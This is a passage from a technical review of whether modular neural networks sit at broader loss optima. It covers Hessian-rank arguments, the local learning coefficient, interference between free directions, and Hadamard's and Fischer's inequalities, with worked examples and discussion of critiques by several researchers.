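The total number of flat directions is certain to rise if the front module is very small. With 5 parameters before the interface and 195 after it, at most 5 + 2 = 7 constraints are independent, which leaves at least 193 flat directions. But a module in Wentworth's sense has many parameters and a small interface, so this case does little to support the hypothesis.

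A large front module can help if small changes to its parameters don't affect its summary, as happens when the relevant ReLU neurons are off. The module's entries in every gradient are then zero, so at most two constraints are independent and at least 198 directions are flat. This is probably the best case for the argument, because a module that makes a clear-cut decision might well behave roughly like this. However, a small interface alone does not ensure that the module behaves this way.

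### Becker-Kahn's criticisms

Becker-Kahn commented on both posts. In the discussion of McDougall and colleagues' formula, Becker-Kahn pointed out that its derivation treats the network's output as a single number, although most networks have several outputs. With several outputs, the Hessian at perfect loss becomes

H = Σₓ JᵀMJ

where J contains the derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter, and M contains the second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. For squared error, M only multiplies everything by a constant. For other losses it can mix the outputs together, and the Hessian is no longer a simple table of inner products.

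Bushnaq replied that the calculation was an example for a network with one output, and asked whether any loss used in practice mixes outputs. If M is diagonal, it only gives some outputs more weight than others. Becker-Kahn agreed that the point was less important than it had first seemed.

The loss usually used for classifiers and language models does mix outputs. It turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, so raising one score lowers the other probabilities. Hebbar had already noted this exception and suggested treating the probabilities as the outputs, which restores the result about rank. Even without that change, M can't add curvature to a flat direction, because a step that leaves every output unchanged to first order has zero curvature whatever M is.

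The assumption of perfect loss is a bigger limitation for these networks. A classifier trained on definite labels never reaches zero loss, since it can always lower its loss by becoming more confident. Hebbar considered only regression, in which a network predicts numbers.

Becker-Kahn also asked what a "feature" is. In McDougall and colleagues' calculation, it seemed to be just an entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the parameters. The word seems natural in their example, a network that outputs θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos(x), because the derivatives are 1, x and cos(x). But this output is linear in the parameters, so its derivatives don't depend on them, whereas the derivatives in a network with several layers usually do.

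Bushnaq answered that a feature, as interpretability researchers such as Chris Olah use the word, is a function from the network's input to the activation of a neuron or a combination of neurons. For very small parameter changes, a deep network behaves like one large linear layer. If many layers together approximate cos(x) for the final layer to use, the approximation still enters the gradient as cos(x).

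This works well for the final layer. In the network that outputs v · max(0, wx + c) + d, the derivative with respect to v is the neuron's activation. But the derivative with respect to w is vx when the neuron is on and zero when it is off, and no neuron in the network has that activation. This derivative combines the neuron's input with its effect on the output. The formula therefore counts independent ways of changing the output, which aren't always features in Olah's sense. Bushnaq accepted that the approach couldn't be quite right when the network wasn't at an optimum, which was why the project planned to find orthogonal features one layer at a time. He described the formula as "a suggestive hint" rather than a proof that this was the right way to define features.

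Becker-Kahn's broadest criticism was that the calculations use nothing specific to neural networks. They apply to almost any smooth function with adjustable parameters, so it would be surprising if they led to a significant discovery about deep learning. Becker-Kahn also warned that "information loss" could become little more than another name for low rank. A stronger argument would have to use facts about how networks are initialized, how they train or how their layers fit together.

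Another objection was that networks often have far more training examples than parameters, so the count N − n does not guarantee any flat directions. Any that exist must then come from dependence among the features, and the general formula gives no reason to expect more dependence in a modular network.

Hebbar later agreed that the written part of the post used no significant facts about neural networks, and said it was groundwork for a claim about ReLU networks in an accompanying video. The argument about merged inputs does use one such fact, that later layers depend on the input only through earlier ones. But Hebbar no longer thought the exact claim was relevant to practical networks. Hebbar thought a version with a small determinant in place of low rank might be salvageable, but doubted its value.

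## The argument from free directions that do not interfere

The arguments so far rely on counting flat directions one at a time. But two changes to a network can be harmless separately and harmful together, so the count can overstate how freely the parameters can move. In May 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues used this observation to make a new argument for modularity. They reasoned that free directions might interfere with each other in an undivided network but shouldn't if they are in separate modules. Other things being equal, a modular network should then have more freedom in total and sit at a broader optimum.

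The Hessian can't reveal this kind of interference, which may appear only in higher-order terms of the loss. They therefore measured breadth with the local learning coefficient (LLC).

### The local learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near an optimum whose loss exceeds the optimum's by less than ε. Lowering ε shrinks this region, and for small ε the volume roughly follows a power law:

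V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. Formally, it is the slope of log V against log ε in the limit of small ε:

λ = lim (ε → 0) d log V(ε) / d log ε

A low LLC means that the region shrinks slowly as ε falls, so the optimum is broad.

If the loss is a paraboloid with no flat directions, the ellipsoid formula gives a volume proportional to ε^(N/2), so λ = N/2. If N_free of the N parameters have no effect on the loss, the region keeps its full extent along those and shrinks only along the others, in proportion to √ε for each. This gives

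λ = ½(N − N_free)

which is half the number of parameters that matter. In an interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet gives the example of a loss that is a sum of eight squares in a space of ten parameters. Its LLC is 4. The sizes of the curvatures affect only the constant c, so the losses w² and 100w² both have an LLC of ½.

The Hessian does not determine the LLC when the loss is flatter than a parabola. A comment on the post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* uses the loss w^(2k), with a single parameter w. This loss is below ε when w is within ε^(1/(2k)) of zero, so the region has length 2ε^(1/(2k)) and the LLC is the exponent, 1/(2k). The LLC is therefore ½ for w², ¼ for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶. If ε falls from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, the region becomes 100 times shorter for w² but only 10 times shorter for w⁴. The Hessian at w =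 0 is zero for w⁴, for w⁶ and for a parameter that has no effect on the loss.

Half the rank of the Hessian is a lower bound on the LLC. *From Global to Local* (2025) gives an upper bound of half the codimension, where the codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of solutions. In purely linear networks, the LLC equals this upper bound. The table applies both bounds to some small examples, the last of which is the network from the previous section that outputs (a² + b²)x when the correct output is zero.

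| Loss | Half the Hessian's rank | LLC | Half the codimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| w⁴ | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| (ab − 1)² | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| (a² + b²)² | 0 | ½ | 1 |

Nobody can compute these volumes exactly for a large network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes the usual estimate. Researchers sample parameter settings around the trained network, favouring those with low loss, and measure the average rise in loss. The estimate is this average multiplied by a constant that reflects how strongly the sampling favours low loss. For the loss w^(2k), the method returns exactly 1/(2k).

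### Measuring behaviour at a finite scale

Bushnaq and colleagues thought the LLC needed changes before it could describe the inside of a trained network. Two networks can have the same loss and still compute different functions, for example if one makes larger errors on some inputs and smaller errors on others. The LLC is also well defined only at a minimum, and training usually stops before reaching one.

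To solve both problems, they replaced the training loss with a behavioural loss, which compares a network to the trained network instead of to the correct answers:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

Here θ* is the trained network's parameter vector, f_θ(x) is the output of a network with parameters θ on input x, and n is the number of inputs. The behavioural loss is zero at θ* and never negative, so θ* minimises it however badly the trained network performs. An analysis using this loss therefore does not need the assumption of a perfect fit, which limited the formulas of Hebbar and of McDougall and colleagues.

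The change has a cost, though. Training responds to the training loss, and away from a perfect fit the two losses have different shapes. An optimum that is broad in behavioural loss isn't necessarily the kind of broad region that training would find. (At a perfect fit with squared error, the two losses are identical.)

Their other change concerns the limit of small ε. In that limit only exact degeneracy lowers the LLC, but a real network implements its algorithm with some noise, and a researcher might want to treat two nearly identical functions as one. They therefore drop the limit and take the slope at a chosen loss scale:

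λ(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε

The paper's example is the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms both equal c⁴ at w = c. When ε is much larger than c⁴, the quartic term dominates, the region has length of about 2ε^(1/4), and λ(ε) is about ¼. When ε is much smaller than c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, the length is about 2√ε/c, and λ(ε) is about ½. The paper mistakenly puts the crossover at c^(1/4) instead of c⁴. For c = 0.1, the crossover is near ε = 0.0001, and λ(ε) is 0.26 at ε = 0.01, 0.36 at ε = 0.0001 and 0.50 at ε = 0.000001.

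The effective parameter count is twice this coefficient, calculated for the behavioural loss:

N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε)

In the simple quadratic case, the effective parameter count equals N − N_free. In the example with c = 0.1, w counts as about half a parameter at a coarse scale and as a whole one at a fine scale. How to choose ε is an open problem. One suggestion in the paper is to base it on how much networks differ when they learn the same task from different random starting points.

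### Where free directions come from

For the weight that connects neuron j in one layer to neuron i in the next, the entry in the behavioural gradient is the product of neuron j's activation and the sensitivity of the network's output to neuron i's total input. Redundancy in either factor produces directions of zero curvature.

Suppose the third neuron in a layer always has an activation equal to the sum of the first two. For any neuron in the next layer, raising the weight from the third neuron and lowering the weights from the first two by the same amount leaves the total input unchanged. If the next layer has 50 neurons, this gives 50 free directions. They stay free at any distance, and none interferes with the others. In practice activations are rarely exactly dependent, but a combination of activations that varies by less than about √ε counts as zero at the scale ε.

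These weights could still affect the output on inputs outside the training data, where the dependence may not hold. Weight decay reduces this risk because it pushes weights towards zero when they have no effect on the training outputs. The network's output then tends not to change with variation that was absent from the training data.

The other factor, the sensitivities, can be redundant in the same way. If two neurons in the next layer always affect the output identically, the effects of raising a weight into one and lowering the matching weight into the other by the same amount cancel to first order. With 30 neurons in the earlier layer, this gives 30 directions of zero curvature. These directions aren't always free, because a larger step can change the sensitivities.

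A third source of freedom is ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same inputs. Such a group behaves like a linear layer, so its neurons can mix their signals as long as the next layer's weights undo the mixing. A group of s neurons has s² free directions, provided that their incoming weights are independent. Ten neurons with different firing patterns have only ten free directions, one for each neuron, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes nothing. If all ten fire together, they have 100, and if they form two synchronised groups of five, they have 50. A layer therefore has more free directions when it performs fewer distinct nonlinear operations. Attention heads that attend to the same positions have a similar freedom.

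The three sources can overlap, so adding up their totals may count some directions twice. Bushnaq and colleagues also didn't expect the list to be complete.

They did prove that two of the sources, dependent activations and synchronised neurons, allow a description of the network with fewer connections. In the example where the third neuron is the sum of the first two, one can add the third neuron's outgoing weights to those of the other two, then set the third neuron's to zero. This removes fifty connections without changing the network's outputs on its training data. The result links degeneracy to simple structure, but removing connections separates modules only if those connections happen to lie between groups of neurons.

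### When free directions interfere

The smallest example has two parameters, a and b. If the loss depends on neither, both are free and the low-loss region is the whole neighbourhood. Its volume then doesn't change with ε, so the LLC is 0.

Now let the loss be a²b², the cross-shaped case from earlier, and start at a = b = 0. Each parameter is free only while the other stays at zero. The toy network that outputs abx has this behavioural loss if both its weights are zero.

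Inside the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the area of the low-loss region is

V(ε) = 2√ε · (2 + ln(1/ε))

This fits the general law in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which allows a power of the logarithm to multiply ε^λ. The logarithm changes too slowly to affect the exponent, so the LLC is ½ and the effective parameter count is 1. Two directions that are each free on their own therefore provide only one full degree of freedom. At a finite scale the count is slightly lower, about 0.82 for ε = 0.0001.

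Free directions can interfere heavily in bigger networks. In the earlier linear network with 20 inputs, 22 hidden neurons and 20 outputs, the frugal solution had 804 directions of zero curvature and the wasteful one had 480. But the frugal solution's first layer passes on only two numbers, which leaves 20 dimensions of the hidden layer idle. The output stays the same if only the first layer sends a signal into an idle dimension, or if only the second layer gives that dimension weight. Doing both changes the output, just as the loss a²b² rises from zero only when a and b are both nonzero.

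The largest family of solutions that touches the frugal one divides the idle dimensions equally, ten for each layer, so both layers have rank 12. The formula from Singh and colleagues gives 20 · 12 + 20 · 12 − 12 · 12 = 336 constraints for this family. Because the LLC of a linear network is half the codimension, the frugal solution has an effective parameter count of 336, although its Hessian has a rank of only 76. The wasteful solution's count is 400, so the frugal solution is still broader, but by 64 directions instead of 324. A typical solution in the rank-12 family passes 12 numbers between the layers and has the same LLC as the frugal solution, which passes two, so by this measure a solution with a smaller interface is not always broader.

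### Modules that do not interact

To apply this to modules, Bushnaq and colleagues consider two that sit side by side, each with its own inputs and outputs. The network's parameters fall into three sets: those inside the first module (θ₁), those inside the second (θ₂), and the connections between the modules. They begin with all the connections between modules at zero and keep them there. The behavioural loss is then a sum of two separate parts:

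L_B = L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂)

A change to one module can't affect whether a change to the other is harmless. When losses in separate parameters add, so do their LLCs, which follows from a general theorem in Lin's (2010) *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*. If each module has 100 parameters and their effective parameter counts are 60 and 70, the network has an effective count of 130 and 70 degrees of freedom, 40 from one module and 30 from the other.

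The most solid part of the argument uses another of Lin's results, that the LLC can't fall when the loss increases everywhere. So if letting the modules interact only adds positive terms to the loss, such as a²b², the optimum can't become broader.

Interaction can also add negative terms, however. In the toy network near a = b = 1, write a = 1 + u and b = 1 + v. For small changes the loss is about

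(u + v)² = u² + v² + 2uv

The last term, the interaction, lowers the LLC from 1 to ½, so here it creates the network's free direction. The argument from interference is a comparison between networks whose free directions are otherwise the same, and it doesn't cover directions that exist only because two parts can compensate for each other.

### The cost of an interface

Modules in a useful network usually have to exchange information. Suppose the second module uses m quantities, v₁ to v_m, from inside the first. A change that preserves the first module's output might still alter one of these quantities and so interfere with changes to the second module. The only changes to the first module guaranteed not to interfere are those that preserve all m quantities as well as its output.

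Bushnaq and colleagues express this by adding a penalty to the first module's loss:

L₁,C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₓ (vᵢ(θ₁, x) − vᵢ(θ₁*, x))²

The extra terms can only raise the LLC. With the connections between the modules held at their trained values, the network's effective parameter count is taken to be twice the sum of the LLCs of L₁,C and L₂. Each additional quantity in the interface adds a constraint, so a smaller interface should mean a lower count and a broader optimum.

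This is close to Wentworth's original argument, with a better measure of breadth. Like the original, it leaves out changes to the interface that the second module compensates for, so the sum is only an upper limit on the effective parameter count. For the toy network at a = b = 1, with a and b as the two modules, the sum is 2 but the actual count is 1. A larger interface raises the upper limit but doesn't necessarily raise the count.

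### A measure for finding modules

An interface quantity vᵢ matters less if the second module barely uses it. Suppose vᵢ reaches that module through a single weight wᵢ. Changing vᵢ by δ changes the module's output in proportion to wᵢδ, which adds about wᵢ²δ² to the loss. To keep the extra loss below ε, δ must stay below about √ε/wᵢ.

If ε is 0.0001 and vᵢ could otherwise change by up to 1, a weight of 1 limits the change to 0.01, two orders of magnitude smaller. A weight of 0.1 limits it to 0.1, one order smaller. A weight of 0.01 doesn't limit it at all, so the connection is effectively absent at this scale.

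Bushnaq and colleagues assume that every connection of strength 1 would remove the same number of degrees of freedom, γ̃, and that the constraints are independent. A connection of strength wᵢ, between √ε and 1, then removes

γᵢ = (1 − 2 log wᵢ / log ε) · γ̃

The penalty for a connection of weight wᵢ is proportional to log(wᵢ/√ε). For ε = 0.0001, it is γ̃ for a weight of 1, half of γ̃ for a weight of 0.1 and zero for a weight of 0.01. One suggested way to find modules is to look for the division of a network that minimises the sum of these logarithms over all connections between modules.

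Adding up the logarithms can give a very different result from adding up the strengths. At ε = 0.0001, two connections of strength 0.1 count as much as one connection of strength 1, because the weak connections contribute one order of magnitude each and the strong one contributes two. The choice of ε can also change which division is better. At ε = 0.000001, the two weak connections contribute four orders of magnitude in total and the strong one contributes three, so a division that cuts the strong connection is better than one that cuts the two weak ones.

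The derivation has a flaw, but the measure can still be justified. For a fixed weight above √ε, the constraint multiplies the volume by about (√ε/wᵢ)^γ̃. The weight affects only the constant in front of the power of ε, so under the paper's definition of the effective parameter count, a weak connection counts as much as a strong one. The logarithm instead measures the volume lost at the scale ε. This is arguably closer to the original idea of breadth, and it answers Bushnaq's earlier objection that counting flat directions ignores how steep the others are. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates volumes of this kind directly, from how far a network's output probabilities change, which might offer a better test than the LLC.

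The assumption of independence is harder to fix. If two connections carry copies of the same signal, the measure counts both. To remove such duplicates, the paper proposes an "interaction basis", which describes each layer by combinations of neurons. *The Local Interaction Basis* tests a version of this basis and reports finding circuits in toy models but no modules in language models.

### Conditions on the argument

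Bushnaq and colleagues call the argument heuristic and claim only that modularity goes with a lower effective parameter count "all else equal", so a particular non-modular network could still have a lower LLC than a modular one. They name two ways the argument could fail in practice. First, modularity might raise the effective parameter count for some other reason, for instance if separate modules each need their own copy of a calculation that an undivided network does once. Second, real tasks might not have modular solutions with low loss.

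The argument also leaves out free directions that change the connections between modules. These connections make up a large share of the parameters in a fully connected network. For example, if two layers of 100 neurons are each split in half between two modules, 5,000 of the 10,000 weights connecting the layers run between modules. The argument doesn't show how many of these weights are free, or whether changing them would interfere with the freedom inside the modules. The researchers had no compelling reason to think that non-modular networks have an advantage here, but they couldn't rule it out.

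Non-modular solutions might also be much more common, as Qian and colleagues argued for their four-function task. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) includes a proof comparing the volume of "compositional" solutions, which give each basic operation its own neuron, with the volume of all solutions. The estimate for all solutions includes an extra factor of W^(P(L−1)), where W is the number of neurons in each layer, P the number of operations and L the number of layers. For two operations in three layers of ten neurons, this factor is 10,000. However, the proof counts a solution as compositional only if the operations are in the first hidden layer. This excludes equally tidy solutions in later layers, so the factor exaggerates how rare modular solutions are.

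Extra copies of a solution also multiply the total volume only by a constant, so they leave the LLC unchanged. Suppose there are 10,000 non-modular solutions for every modular one, but the modular one has two fewer effective parameters, and the solutions are otherwise alike. The modular solution's LLC is then lower by 1, and its volume exceeds that of all 10,000 others combined once ε falls below 0.0001. At larger ε, the non-modular solutions have more volume in total. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that singular learning theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, not for gradient descent, so these volumes may not determine which solution training finds.

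As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof, a direct test or a retraction of the argument. Li, in *Symmetry, degeneracy and effective dimensions of neural networks*, proposed a student project to look for emerging modules with the LLC, but the proposal has no results. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiments in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, which Bushnaq co-wrote. They trained "student" networks with a hidden layer of 3 to 20 neurons to imitate a "teacher" with ten hidden neurons. They then counted how many of the steepest directions of the behavioural loss they needed to recover a given level of performance.

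Each additional neuron gave the student 21 more parameters. It added 10.8 directions to the count while the student was narrower than the teacher, but only 1.7 once the student was as wide as the teacher. So when a network is large enough for its task, most of a new neuron's parameters add free directions, whether or not the network has modules. On handwritten digits the count kept growing as the network widened, possibly because even the widest network, with 160 neurons in each hidden layer, was still using its extra capacity.

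Matveev and colleagues also tried removing individual weights or whole neurons, but these methods left most of the extra redundancy in the student networks. The redundant directions seem to combine many parameters from across the network. This supports looking for modules in a better basis than individual neurons, but the experiments didn't compare modular networks with undivided ones.

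## The case against: separate parts may narrow an optimum

Two parameters that interact usually give a broader optimum, as measured by the Hessian, than two independent ones, because a change in one can partly make up for a change in the other. This contradicts the interference argument, in which interaction between modules makes the optimum narrower. The objection first appeared as a correction to the last of Wentworth's 2021 arguments.

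### The determinant argument

Wentworth offered the argument as a more exact version of the claim that modularity contains damage. For two parameters with curvatures f₁₁ and f₂₂, let f₁₂ be the interaction term, the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian. The determinant is then

f₁₁f₂₂ − f₁₂²

A larger interaction, whether positive or negative, makes the determinant smaller. Wentworth used the determinant to measure a peak's width and concluded that, all else equal, a peak is broadest when the interaction is small. Wentworth added that the result extends to groups of parameters, so weakly interacting modules should give broad peaks.

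A reader objected in the comments that this seemed backwards. With one parameter, the determinant is the second derivative, and a larger second derivative means a narrower peak. Wentworth replied that a sign error was "embarrassingly plausible" and would make the argument "exactly wrong". Another commenter tried a Taylor expansion and also got the opposite result to Wentworth's.

The objection is correct. In the volume formula from *Hessian and Basin volume*, the square root of the determinant is in the denominator, so a large determinant means a small volume. Suppose two parameters x and y each have a curvature of 1 and interact with strength 0.6. The loss is

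½x² + ½y² + 0.6xy

Its determinant is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, compared with 1 without the interaction, so the low-loss area is 1/√0.64 = 1.25 times as large.

Raising both parameters by 0.1 adds 0.016 to the loss, compared with 0.010 without the interaction. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 adds only 0.004. The interaction therefore makes the low-loss region about 20% shorter in the first direction but more than 50% longer in the second, so it is larger overall.

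### The repair through the inverse Hessian

Wentworth explained the intuition behind the argument by comparing a round peak, which has a large volume, with a long, narrow one, which has a small volume. The round peak is larger if the squared semi-axes have the same sum for both peaks, but smaller if the curvatures have the same sum. Wentworth suspected that the result depended on what was kept fixed, and suggested that the diagonal entries of the Hessian might have been the wrong choice.

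A possible repair, also in the thread, is to use the inverse of the Hessian. For a Gaussian distribution, the inverse Hessian of the negative log density is the covariance matrix, which measures the distribution's spread. A large determinant of this matrix does mean a broad peak. If its diagonal entries stay fixed, interaction makes the determinant smaller, and Wentworth's conclusion follows.

The Hessian's diagonal determines how far a parameter can move while the others stay fixed, and the inverse Hessian's diagonal determines how far it can move if the others adjust to compensate. The table compares the two ways of adding the same relative interaction, 0.6 times the diagonal, when the permitted extra loss is 0.02.

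| | Each parameter's own curvature | Range when moved alone | Range with compensation | Relative area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Interaction, Hessian's diagonal fixed | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Interaction, inverse Hessian's diagonal fixed | 1.56 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the area shrinks because each parameter's own curvature has risen by 56%. The repair is algebraically correct, but it assumes that parameters in a tangled system are individually more sensitive than those in a modular one. That assumption needs separate support. The claim about contained damage was meant to provide it, but Qian and colleagues calculated for noise in neurons that spreading a disturbance over several outputs needn't increase the total error.

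The repair also has a technical problem. The off-diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian only roughly match those of the Hessian, though the comment that proposed the repair says they are basically the same. If parameter 1 interacts with 2, and 2 with 3, the inverse generally has a nonzero entry for 1 and 3, even if these two don't interact directly. The problem doesn't arise for modules that don't interact at all, because the inverse's entries between them are also zero.

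### Hadamard's inequality

The two-parameter result holds for any number of parameters. Hadamard's inequality, a standard theorem about matrices, states that if all the eigenvalues of H are positive, then

det H ≤ h₁₁ · h₂₂ · … · h_NN

where the terms on the right are H's diagonal entries. The two sides are equal only if every off-diagonal entry is zero. For fixed diagonal entries, then, an optimum is narrowest when no parameters interact.

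The proof starts by rescaling each parameter so that its own curvature is 1. The diagonal entries then add up to N, and so do the eigenvalues, because the two sums are always equal. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal. The determinant is therefore at most 1, its value when the parameters don't interact.

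Parameters within a module can interact, so the more relevant result is a generalisation called Fischer's inequality. If H₁ and H₂ are the parts of the Hessian that belong to two modules, then det H ≤ det H₁ · det H₂. The two sides are equal only if no parameter in one module interacts with any parameter in the other. Adding interaction between the modules without changing H₁ or H₂ therefore broadens the optimum, as long as it stays an optimum.

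Small effects compound quickly in many dimensions. Suppose two modules have 100 parameters each, all with a curvature of 1, and each parameter interacts with one partner in the other module. An interaction of 0.1 in every pair multiplies the total volume by about 1.65. An interaction of 0.6 multiplies the volume by 1.25 for each pair, or by nearly five billion across all 100 pairs.

Real networks have eigenvalues of zero, so both sides of the inequality can be zero. A commenter on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* considers any analysis that ignores this "inherently flawed". Hebbar's fix, adding a small constant to every eigenvalue, also makes the comparison work again, because it adds the same constant to each diagonal entry without changing the interactions. For the toy network that outputs abx, all four entries of the Hessian at a = b = 1 equal 2. With a constant of 0.01, the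 determinant is 2.01² − 2² = 0.0401. Without the interaction it would be about 4.04, so the interaction makes the area about ten times larger.

The flatness measures that *Hessian and Basin volume* criticises can't detect any of this because they track the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. The trace also equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so the interaction terms, which are off the diagonal, don't affect it. In the example with curvatures of 1, the trace is 2 with or without the interaction.

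### Orthogonal features

In the feature formula of McDougall and colleagues, each entry of the Hessian is an inner product of two features. The diagonal entries are the squared sizes of the features, and the off-diagonal entries measure their overlap. Hadamard's inequality therefore implies that, for features of fixed size, the basin is narrowest when all the features are orthogonal. McDougall and colleagues didn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formula and the inequality alone.

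With two features of size 1, the area is proportional to 1/sin φ, where φ is the angle between them. It is smallest at 90° and twice as large at 30°. At 0° the features are the same, and the network has a free direction.

The network in the earlier example, which outputs a + bx + cx² and has training inputs of −1, 0 and 1, has a Hessian with determinant 4. Replacing the feature x² with √3(x² − ⅔), which has the same size on these inputs but is orthogonal to the other two features, raises the determinant to 12. Both networks have three parameters and can fit any three target values exactly, but the one with orthogonal features has a low-loss region about 1.7 times smaller.

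Features in modules with unrelated functions should overlap little. If the modules feed separate outputs and the loss is the squared error, their features don't overlap at all. So splitting a network into independent modules would narrow its optimum, unless the modular version needed fewer or smaller features.

That exception could easily matter more than the rule. To make up for the lost interaction of 0.6 in each of the 100 pairs, the modular network would need either features about 11% smaller or about ten more free directions, each of which multiplies the volume by about ten if the constant is 0.01. Ten is a small fraction of 200 directions, and the small interface in the earlier linear network produced hundreds of free directions, although interference cancelled most of that advantage.

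Independent modules also don't always have orthogonal features. Suppose two modules read unrelated parts of the input, each sends a signal that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a single output is the weighted sum of the two signals. The signals are statistically independent, but both are 1 a quarter of the time, so the two weights' features have a relative overlap of 0.5. Signals from ReLU neurons are never negative, so they tend to overlap in the same way. The loss of breadth is therefore largest for modules with separate outputs, the case that Bushnaq and colleagues started from.

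### Severed connections

In a densely connected architecture, a modular network still has connections between its modules, but their weights are zero. Keeping a weight at zero can be just as strict a requirement as keeping it at any other value, so a modular network does not necessarily have more free parameters.

One example is a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, which has to copy each input to its own output. The inputs are uncorrelated and their squares average 1. In the modular solution, four of the eight weights equal 1 and form two separate chains, each running from an input through a hidden neuron to an output. The other four weights, which could connect the chains, equal 0. Changing any one of the eight by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss, so the loss has a curvature of 2 along every weight. The curvature is the same for all eight because an unwanted signal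 from the wrong input adds as much loss as an equal error in the signal from the right one.

The weight of a severed connection can vary on its own without affecting the loss only if the neuron that sends the signal is inactive, or if the network's output doesn't depend on the neuron that receives it. Two modules that are both in use meet neither condition, so potentially every weight between them has to stay near zero, which narrows the optimum. The calculation by Bushnaq and colleagues leaves out this effect.

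If the architecture lacks connections between the parts, there are no weights between them to hold in place. In the sparse versions of Béna and Goodman's two-digit network, most of the possible connections between the groups are not parameters. But the parameter space of such a network has fewer dimensions, so the volume of its optimum can't be compared directly with that of a fully connected network, just as a length can't be compared with an area.

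### Two kinds of interaction

Fischer's inequality implies that interaction between modules broadens an optimum, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it can only narrow one. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they concern different pairs of directions. The sources don't compare them, but the algebra of the two-parameter case reconciles them.

At a minimum of the loss, f₁₁f₂₂ − f₁₂² can't be negative, since otherwise some combined change to the two parameters would lower the loss. So if a parameter's own curvature f₁₁ is zero, the interaction term f₁₂ must be zero too. The Hessian therefore has nonzero interaction terms only between parameters that each raise the loss when changed alone. When two such parameters interact, a change in one can compensate for a change in the other.

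Free directions are the opposite case. If the loss is at its minimum and moving either of two parameters alone doesn't change it, moving both can only leave it unchanged or raise it. This kind of interaction never broadens the optimum, and it doesn't appear in the Hessian.

It comes instead from the second derivatives of the network's outputs, which drop out of the Hessian at a perfect fit but still affect the loss at higher order. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* describes these derivatives as measuring how changes to the weights interact in their effect on the output.

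Both kinds of interaction occur in the network that outputs abx. If a changes by u and b changes by v, the output changes by

(bu + av + uv)x

When a = b = 1, the first two terms dominate for small changes, so the weights can compensate for each other. When a = b = 0, only the uv term remains, and it makes the weights interfere with each other.

However, the uv term removes freedom only when no adjustment in the other directions can correct the error. At a = b = 1, slightly raising both weights cancels the error, so the free path only bends.

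Separating two modules can therefore narrow an optimum, by removing compensation between constrained directions, or broaden it, by preventing interference between free ones. Which effect is larger can depend on the loss scale ε, because partial overlap between features multiplies the volume by a constant, whereas interference can change the LLC, which is the exponent of ε. In the example with 100 interacting pairs, the constant favoured the undivided network by a factor of about five billion. If the modular network had an LLC lower by 1 and the two were otherwise alike, its volume would be larger only once ε fell below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is smaller than any scale likely to matter in training.

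### A fair comparison

Algebra that fixes the curvatures in advance can't settle the question, because a modular network and an undivided one will usually have different curvatures. To settle it, one would measure the low-loss volume, at a stated ε, around a modular network and an undivided one that compute the same function, have the same number of parameters (including any severed connections) and use the same data. The same test would answer Byrnes's objection, which also depends on comparing a modular network with an undivided one of equal size.

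In a mixed solution for the linear network that copies two inputs, one hidden neuron carries the sum of the inputs divided by √2, the other carries their difference divided by √2, and the second layer recovers the original inputs. This is the modular solution with its hidden layer rotated by 45°. The rotation preserves distances in parameter space and leaves the loss unchanged, so the two optima are equally broad.

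The interactions in the modular and mixed solutions differ only in how they are distributed across pairs of weights. There are 16 ways to pair a first-layer weight with a second-layer weight. In the modular solution, four of these pairs interact, each with a Hessian entry of 2. In the mixed solution, all 16 pairs interact, with entries of 1 or −1. The squares of the entries add up to 16 in both cases, so fewer interactions needn't mean less interaction in total.

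The tie depends on linearity. ReLU neurons can mix their signals freely only if they switch on for the same inputs, so in a nonlinear network the modular and mixed solutions are no longer rotated copies of each other. One of the counts by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests how modularity could then narrow the optimum. Two independent modules might form two equal groups of synchronised neurons, which have only half as many free directions as a single group of the same neurons. But the modular network could have the broader optimum if an undivided network needed many more distinct firing patterns to do the same job.

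For networks too large for an explicit Hessian, *Hessian and Basin volume* recommends stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which estimates the distribution of the eigenvalues. One then adds the constant to each eigenvalue and estimates the product. This works well only if the constant is much larger than the errors in the estimated eigenvalues. Another method measures how far the low-loss region extends in random directions, but in practice it uses far too few samples and its results tend to track the trace. Even a perfect estimate of the determinant would include only the interactions that broaden an optimum. A fair test would therefore also need the volume itself, or the LLC at a finite scale, to detect interference between free directions.

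## Whether modules can be found in trained networks

A researcher must be able to tell a modular network from an undivided one before comparing them. Béna and Goodman knew where their two groups were because they had built them. An ordinary trained network has no marked boundaries, so a researcher must propose a division into parts and then check whether the parts behave like modules.

### Networks as graphs

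The simplest approach treats the network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and each weight is a link whose strength is the weight's absolute value. Finding modules then means dividing the graph into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

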